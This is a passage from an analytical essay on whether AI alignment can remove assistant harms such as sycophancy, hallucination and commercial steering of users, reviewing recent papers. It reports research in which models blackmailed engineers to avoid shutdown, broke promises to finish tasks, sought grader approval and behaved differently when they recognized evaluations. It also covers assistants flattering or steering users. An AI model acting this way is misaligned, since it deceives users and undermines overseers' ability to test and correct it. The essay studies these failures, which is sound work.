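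The critics could reply that the reversal was also good business. It followed public complaints, and flattery that harms users can lead to lawsuits and lost customers. That is plausible, but it weakens their original claim, because if profit can explain both adding the click signal and withdrawing the result, it doesn't predict which objective a company will choose. Better evidence would be whether a company accepts lower use to fix a problem that outsiders haven't noticed, but outsiders rarely see such decisions.

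The profit motive also doesn't determine which measure a company uses. Chai's three reward models all served the same business, but the one that best prolonged conversations was the worst at bringing people back. Commercial pressure makes a company likely to measure use in some form, but its managers still decide whether to count messages or return visits, whether to include the count in the reward, and whether a tester who thinks a model feels off can stop its release.

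## The argument that alignment cannot remove these harms

If a company's managers decide what to measure and what to release, better training methods can seem beside the point. Some critics conclude that alignment cannot remove the harms of AI assistants at all. They give quite different reasons, but the argument usually has the same form:

1. The harm follows from some feature of AI assistants.
2. Alignment leaves that feature in place.
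3. Nothing else that alignment can do prevents the harm.
4. Therefore, alignment cannot remove the harm.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but critics usually defend only the first two and leave out the third, without which the argument fails. For example, a model still produces text one likely token at a time after post-training, yet a developer can prevent many false statements by rewarding abstention.

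The word "remove" also needs a meaning. As before, let H(v) be how often version v of an assistant causes the harm, and h₀ the highest rate people will accept. The conclusion is then that

$$\min_{v\in A}H(v)>h_0$$

where A is the set of workable versions that alignment can produce.

The set A contains only some of the workable versions of the technology, so a harm can be contingent even if alignment cannot remove it. Suppose the café owner gets bad advice because the free version of his assistant runs a weak model. A cheaper subscription to a stronger model might solve his problem, but setting the price is not part of training.

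The contents of A depend on what alignment means. Narrow alignment can change the training, but it takes the developer's aims, the operator's instructions and the market as given. Broad alignment can change those as well, so it has more versions to choose from, and the lowest rate of harm it can reach is the same or lower. Suppose an assistant praises 40% of doubtful business plans. Retraining it to fit the company's current aims could reduce this to 15%, and changing the aims and incentives too could reduce it to 4%. If people will accept 10%, the critics are right about narrow alignment and wrong about broad alignment. (These figures are invented.)

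People can therefore disagree about alignment while agreeing on the facts. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), a forum post adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, describes most current language models as "pretty well aligned", though evhub is very worried about future ones. Evhub would find it hard to choose between what Claude 3 Opus would want after full reflection and what a typical person would want. The post is about models' values, and a model with decent values can still run in a product whose operator has told the model to sell. Someone whose assistant has just recommended a sponsored flight at twice the price may therefore find the post's assessment absurd.

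### What the impossibility proofs cover

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) give a mathematical version of the argument in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They prove, under certain assumptions, that if training makes a behavior rarer without eliminating it, some input can still trigger it.

The result applies to a language model whose weights no longer change, and it follows logically from its assumptions. It can fail only for a model that violates one of them, such as a model from which training has completely eliminated the behavior. Nobody knows how to confirm that for a large model, so the result is a good reason not to rely on training alone against people determined to misuse an assistant.

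This argument is much less relevant to the harms discussed here. The café owner isn't trying to make his assistant flatter him, and few people would complain about an assistant that flattered users only when they tried hard to make it. A proof that some input would produce flattery doesn't show how often ordinary users send one.

A second proof applies to honest questions. Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, compares the parts of a model to bidders in an auction, each with some knowledge and competing to influence the answer. An ideal answer would report the parts' knowledge truthfully, show no more confidence than that knowledge supports, draw on every relevant part, and be the best answer the knowledge allows. Karpowicz proves that no method of combining the parts can guarantee all four properties when the parts compete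 over a fact they all hold.

Karpowicz's example is a question about how talks between two countries ended. The model has information that the talks took place and that one country wanted a trade agreement, but not about the outcome. It could invent an agreement that cuts tariffs by 15%, which would please the user. It could reply that it has no information, which leaves out the information it does have. Or it could describe the talks and say that it has no information about the result. Karpowicz objects that users may find this last answer irritating and unsatisfying. Each answer therefore has a drawback, but the model can still give a truthful one.

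One version of the proof uses Jensen's inequality, a standard result about averages. In a simplified case, two parts of a model assign probabilities of 90% and 50% to the word that comes next. Their log-losses are 0.11 and 0.69, which average 0.40. A combined forecast of 70% has a loss of 0.36, lower than that average. Karpowicz treats this kind of gap as confidence that the parts didn't supply. The gap disappears if both parts give the word 70%, and it can occur even when the answer is true.

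Karpowicz acknowledges these limits, writing that the result does not prove that every model or every query must fail. The necessity is again logical, but it depends on the parts competing and on a particular way of accounting for their contributions. If the result is read as a claim that false statements are unavoidable, a system that answers from a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" is a counterexample, though it sacrifices much of a chatbot's usefulness.

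### What human feedback cannot teach

Other critics base their argument on how assistants learn. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) lists 23 problems with RLHF and labels ten of them fundamental, meaning that overcoming them would take a method that is no longer RLHF. This claim covers only RLHF, although people often read the list as things alignment can't do. A developer who trains in some other way may avoid these problems. The paper also describes the distinction between fundamental problems and the rest as soft, and some of the cases as marginal.

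Casper and colleagues classify sycophancy as both a tractable and a fundamental problem. Some raters have biases that a model can learn to pander to, which they call tractable because a developer can choose and train raters better. But people can also be misled, and training on their approval then rewards whatever misleads them. They call this fundamental because nobody can make human judgment infallible, especially when optimization favors outputs that exploit its weaknesses.

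The café reply could go wrong in both ways. A rater who enjoys encouragement can learn to mark down empty praise, but one who knows nothing about evening trade on office streets may think the praise is deserved, and instructions about flattery won't change that. The developer could hire someone who has run a café, but it can't hire an expert for every question people ask.

Comparisons also don't record how much better one answer is than another. Casper and colleagues give an example that fits the café case. Suppose every rater gives a pleasant reply a value of 1. A blunt reply is worth 10 to the 40% of raters who see its point and nothing to the 60% who miss it. The blunt reply is worth 4 on average, but it loses 60% of the comparisons, so a reward model fitted to them should score the pleasant reply about 0.4 points higher. Ratings on a scale would capture the difference in value, but people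 find them harder to give and use the scale inconsistently.

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (Cheng, 2026), a position paper with no new experiments, makes the stronger claim that sycophancy is a structural feature of training on positive preferences and that no amount of preference data can eliminate it. Which response is better depends on many things at once. For example, the user's expertise affects both how much detail is right and what counts as helpful. A rater has to reduce all of this to a single choice, which loses most of the information. The choice still reflects agreement with the user, because agreement is easy to spot and tends to occur in responses that seem good.

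This plausibly explains why raters might reward agreement, but it doesn't show that they must. The raters for Community Alignment hardly favored agreement, and preference optimization reduced one form of sycophancy in the Tülu 3 family. Developers can also directly penalize agreement with false claims. If "structural" means that preference training always makes sycophancy worse, Tülu 3 is a counterexample. It could instead mean that some sycophancy always remains, which is a much weaker claim, and nobody has produced a counterexample to it.

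Cheng proposes training models on what people reject. Naming Paris as the capital of Germany is wrong whoever is asking, and each new prohibition rules out more bad answers. Cheng expects that with enough prohibitions, almost any remaining answer will be acceptable. The best support comes from mathematics, where a method that only penalizes wrong reasoning has matched standard reinforcement learning. Cheng also cites Sharma and colleagues to argue that Claude, trained mainly on written principles, is less sycophantic than models trained mainly on preferences. In their tests, however, Claude 1.3 almost always backed down when users challenged it.

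Prohibitions work less well for advice. Applying the rule "Do not praise a bad plan" to the café requires knowing whether the plan is bad, which depends on the rent, the street and the man's savings. An assistant that always replied "I don't know" would also break almost none of the rules. Cheng accepts that helpfulness and tone may need positive preferences, and the café owner's problem is mostly one of helpfulness and tone.

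Even if Cheng is right about preferences, it doesn't follow that alignment can't remove sycophancy. Training on prohibitions is also alignment, and Cheng recommends it because it might succeed where training on preferences fails.

### How well alignment training carries over

Critics can still argue that these harms are unavoidable in practice, because developers don't know how to train a good disposition that lasts outside the situations they trained on. Anthropic has published evidence for and against this claim. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) addresses a failure seen in Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid a shutdown. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved in three fictional scenarios, involving blackmail, sabotage of research and framing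 someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Misbehavior |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the assistant also explains its ethical reasons | about 3% |
| Almost three times as much text of that kind | about 1% |
| Examples of advice to users who face ethical dilemmas themselves | about 1% |

The advice in the last row was only 3 million tokens, compared with about 85 million in the row above, and it was much less like the test. Answer quality mattered a great deal. Without the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the rate was 19%.

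Training on situations like the test improved the test score but did not reduce misbehavior in separate audits, where the model trained on advice did best overall. Anthropic's released models fit the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on situations like the test and almost never blackmailed anyone in it. But in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on situations like the test.

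Kutasov and colleagues think the original training left a gap because nearly all of its safety examples were ordinary chats, while the tests had the model acting on its own with tools. In unfamiliar situations, they suggest, the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AI characters, many of whom come from science fiction. They therefore trained a base model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, which cut its later rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Improvements of this kind lasted through reinforcement learning. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that such documents also affect what a model learns from later training. Two models with identical alignment fine-tuning can adopt different values if they first train on documents about different specifications.

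These results are evidence against the premise that alignment leaves the underlying disposition in place, since better examples changed behavior far beyond the situations they described. But a 19% blackmail rate is still very high, and the tests don't cover the harms of ordinary assistants. Blackmail is also an easy case in one respect, because no company profits from an assistant that blackmails its engineers.

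Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, study failures closer to everyday harms. They had Claude Opus 4.8 search the literature, propose training methods and try them on another model, training it for about half an hour at a time. The methods targeted ten failures of the kind that includes deception and sycophancy, all measurable with public tests. The best methods significantly reduced the failures, including on tests they had not been tuned for, and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also did better than the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Such failures may therefore be quickly becoming easier to reduce in practice, at least where a good test exists, but there is no comparable test for whether a café will fail.

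Lindsey (2026) is more pessimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, written for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, Lindsey judges that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results on blackmail, since Kutasov and colleagues tried several kinds of training that generalized poorly before they found some that worked. Askell and colleagues likewise warn that Claude's behavior may not always match the ideals in its constitution. But poor generalization is a weakness of current methods, so this argument that alignment cannot remove a harm would weaken if those methods improved.

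### Models that learn what the grader wants

Improving alignment methods may not be enough if a model learns to satisfy whoever is grading it. During training, a model that corrects users because it is right to do so will behave the same as one that corrects them because the grader rewards corrections. The two may behave differently later, when the context suggests a different grader or none.

To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents about its grader, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. In the other, these preferences are reversed. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

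The models were checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a training run meant to improve its capabilities, without any safety training.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint mostly did whatever the documents described the grader as rewarding, even when OpenAI's leaders wanted the opposite. The same trend appeared across 14 coding tests in which the documents described style preferences, such as which quotation marks to use. When the documents described a disagreement that did not involve the grader, the results changed much less during training. Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of another model, gpt-oss-120b, that had been trained to cheat on tests. It shifted toward the grader's preference by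 an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been simpler, but capable models can recognize that as a test. In one transcript, a model wrote that it should side with users because graders would reward that. A developer who measured sycophancy with an obvious test could also get answers chosen to please graders. The assistant might correct people when a conversation looked like an evaluation but praise them in ordinary use, and the scores would show no problem. More training against flattery might then only teach it to recognize more evaluations.

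These results are a problem for the view that alignment only needs more of the same training, but they have limits. The o3 checkpoints had no safety training, so the results can't show how much of the tendency remains in a released assistant. Most of the tests were also about code. The early checkpoint was much less sensitive to the grader than the late one, so the tendency is not a fixed feature of language models. It grew with this kind of reinforcement learning, and a different kind might produce less of it.

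### An assistant that does what its company wants

Critics who care mainly about power would say that the trouble starts once researchers solve all of these problems and can make an assistant do exactly what its maker intends. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish direct alignment, in which a system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, in which it pursues society's goals and takes everyone it affects into account. Their "operator" is whoever creates, runs and controls the system, so the term covers both the developer and the operator of an assistant.

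They illustrate the difference with a man called Mark, who builds a recommendation system to keep people engaged on a social network. It works, but it also makes users more polarized. In one version, Mark is dismayed because he never wanted this. He gave the system too narrow a goal, which is a failure of direct alignment. In the other version, he learns about the polarization and carries on. Direct alignment has then succeeded and social alignment has failed, although the software and the polarization are the same in both.

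This version of the argument is very strong against narrow alignment. When an operator wants to steer its customers, better direct alignment makes the assistant better at steering them. In the book experiment, the models already roughly followed their instructions, so training them to do so more faithfully would hardly have helped the readers.

The argument is logically sound only for an assistant defined as doing whatever its operator wants. If the operator wants to mislead people, such an assistant will mislead them. That definition already includes the harm, so it doesn't show that assistants in general must mislead people. The companion app Flourish, which let users leave when they said goodbye, is a counterexample for one kind of product. Developers can also prevent an assistant from following some operator requests, as Anthropic may have done when it trained a model that almost never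 recommended payday lenders.

Korinek and Balwit want society to set some rules for AI systems themselves as well as for the companies behind them. Companies don't always follow rules, and their systems don't always behave as they intended, so they think rules for the systems can prevent some of the failures that rules for companies don't. Rules for software can also be easier to enforce. For instance, it was hard to show that an individual loan officer was biased, but a regulator can test an algorithm for bias by running the same applications through it many times.

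Social alignment has its own limit, because people disagree about what they want. Korinek and Balwit cite Kenneth Arrow's 1950 theorem, which implies that no method short of dictatorship can reliably combine everyone's rankings into one consistent ranking for society. Casper and colleagues consider it a related and fundamental problem that a single reward function can't represent a diverse society. They cite studies in which raters agreed with each other, or with the researchers, only 63% to 77% of the time. This is the only limitation they attribute to AI alignment itself, not just to RLHF.

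This argument rules out an assistant that suits everybody, but alignment might still remove harms that nearly everybody condemns. Korinek and Balwit suggest that a system should follow the rankings on which people broadly agree and leave the rest open. Most people would presumably agree that an assistant shouldn't hide a commission, but they might well disagree about whether it should criticize a plan when the user has asked only for help with the menu.

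### When a competitor will do it anyway

Even a company that wants to serve its users may be unable to afford it. Suppose two companies sell similar assistants and face the same choice between giving plain advice and letting sponsors influence it. The table shows one company's yearly profit in millions of dollars, using invented figures.

| | Rival gives plain advice | Rival steers its users |
|---|---|---|
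| Gives plain advice | 10 | 6 |
| Steers its users | 13 | 8 |

A company earns more by steering, whatever its rival does. It earns 13 million instead of 10 million if the rival doesn't steer, and 8 million instead of 6 million if the rival does. Both companies therefore steer and earn 8 million each, although both would earn 10 million if neither did. Better training can't change this, because both assistants already do what their companies want.

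A rule can remove the incentive to steer users. If each company had to pay 4 million a year for steering them, steering would earn 9 million against a rival that gave plain advice and 4 million against one that steered. Plain advice would earn more in both cases. Korinek and Balwit recommend taxes for harms of this sort when a ban would go too far. They don't object to competition as such. A company that improves its product hurts its rivals, and society accepts this as long as customers benefit and everyone obeys the law.

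The argument concerns commercial chatbots in a competitive market, and the necessity it claims is economic. Whether it holds depends on the numbers. If customers noticed the steering and left, the 13 might fall to 9, and plain advice would pay without any rule. The book experiment gives some reason to doubt that they would notice, because most of the people the assistant tried to persuade noticed no bias, and customers can't leave over steering they don't notice.

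One possible counterexample is Anthropic's ad-free assistant, which the company has so far kept competitive with products that carry ads. Another is OpenAI, which accepted less use of ChatGPT to make it safer and stayed in business. These examples show that a company can give up at least some profitable harm without going under, but two examples over a few years can't show that restraint will be profitable in the long run, especially if investors become less patient. The argument therefore needs evidence of how much a company loses through restraint, which will differ from one harm to another.

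### Aligning institutions along with models

If incentives keep a harm in place, an obvious response is to change the incentives too. Korinek and Balwit propose starting with assessments of how AI systems affect people, like the environmental reviews that governments require before building a highway or an oil pipeline. They also discuss taxes, bans on some uses, minimum standards, and a right for injured people to sue. They think informal pressure matters, since developers care what their colleagues consider ethical, but that it isn't enough for large companies. Korinek has separately proposed an AI Control Council to pursue these aims.

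Organizations that buy assistants can do some of this themselves. *Getting in Contract with Large Language Models* (Kaltenpoth and Müller, 2025) compares a company that adopts a language model to an employer who can't see how hard a new worker will try. Economists recommend that employers screen applicants, monitor their work and pay them in ways that reward good results. For a model, screening means running tests and reading the developer's documentation before choosing it, and monitoring means checking what it tells customers afterward. An airline could have caught an invented refund policy this way, but a traveler who uses a free chatbot has no staff to run these checks.

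One objection is that this use of "alignment" is too broad. If it covers taxes, lawsuits and purchasing rules, then anything that removes a harm counts as alignment, and the claim that alignment can remove the harm is true by definition. Researchers could then count a successful law as an achievement of their field, and companies could cite the field's promise as a reason not to pass such a law.

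Critics can make the same mistake in reverse by defining alignment so narrowly that their claim is true by definition. If alignment means only what happens in training, it can't change a price or an advertising contract. A critic can also protect the claim by refusing to count any success as alignment, for example by calling it engineering when training makes a model less sycophantic, or regulation when a law makes an operator more honest.

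Both sides can make their claims testable by naming a specific safeguard and a result that would count as failure. The claim that broad alignment can stop hidden persuasion is too vague to test. A testable version is that requiring a warning and labels on sponsored products will bring people's choices close to what they would be with a neutral assistant. The small effect of labels in the book experiment suggests that this version is false.
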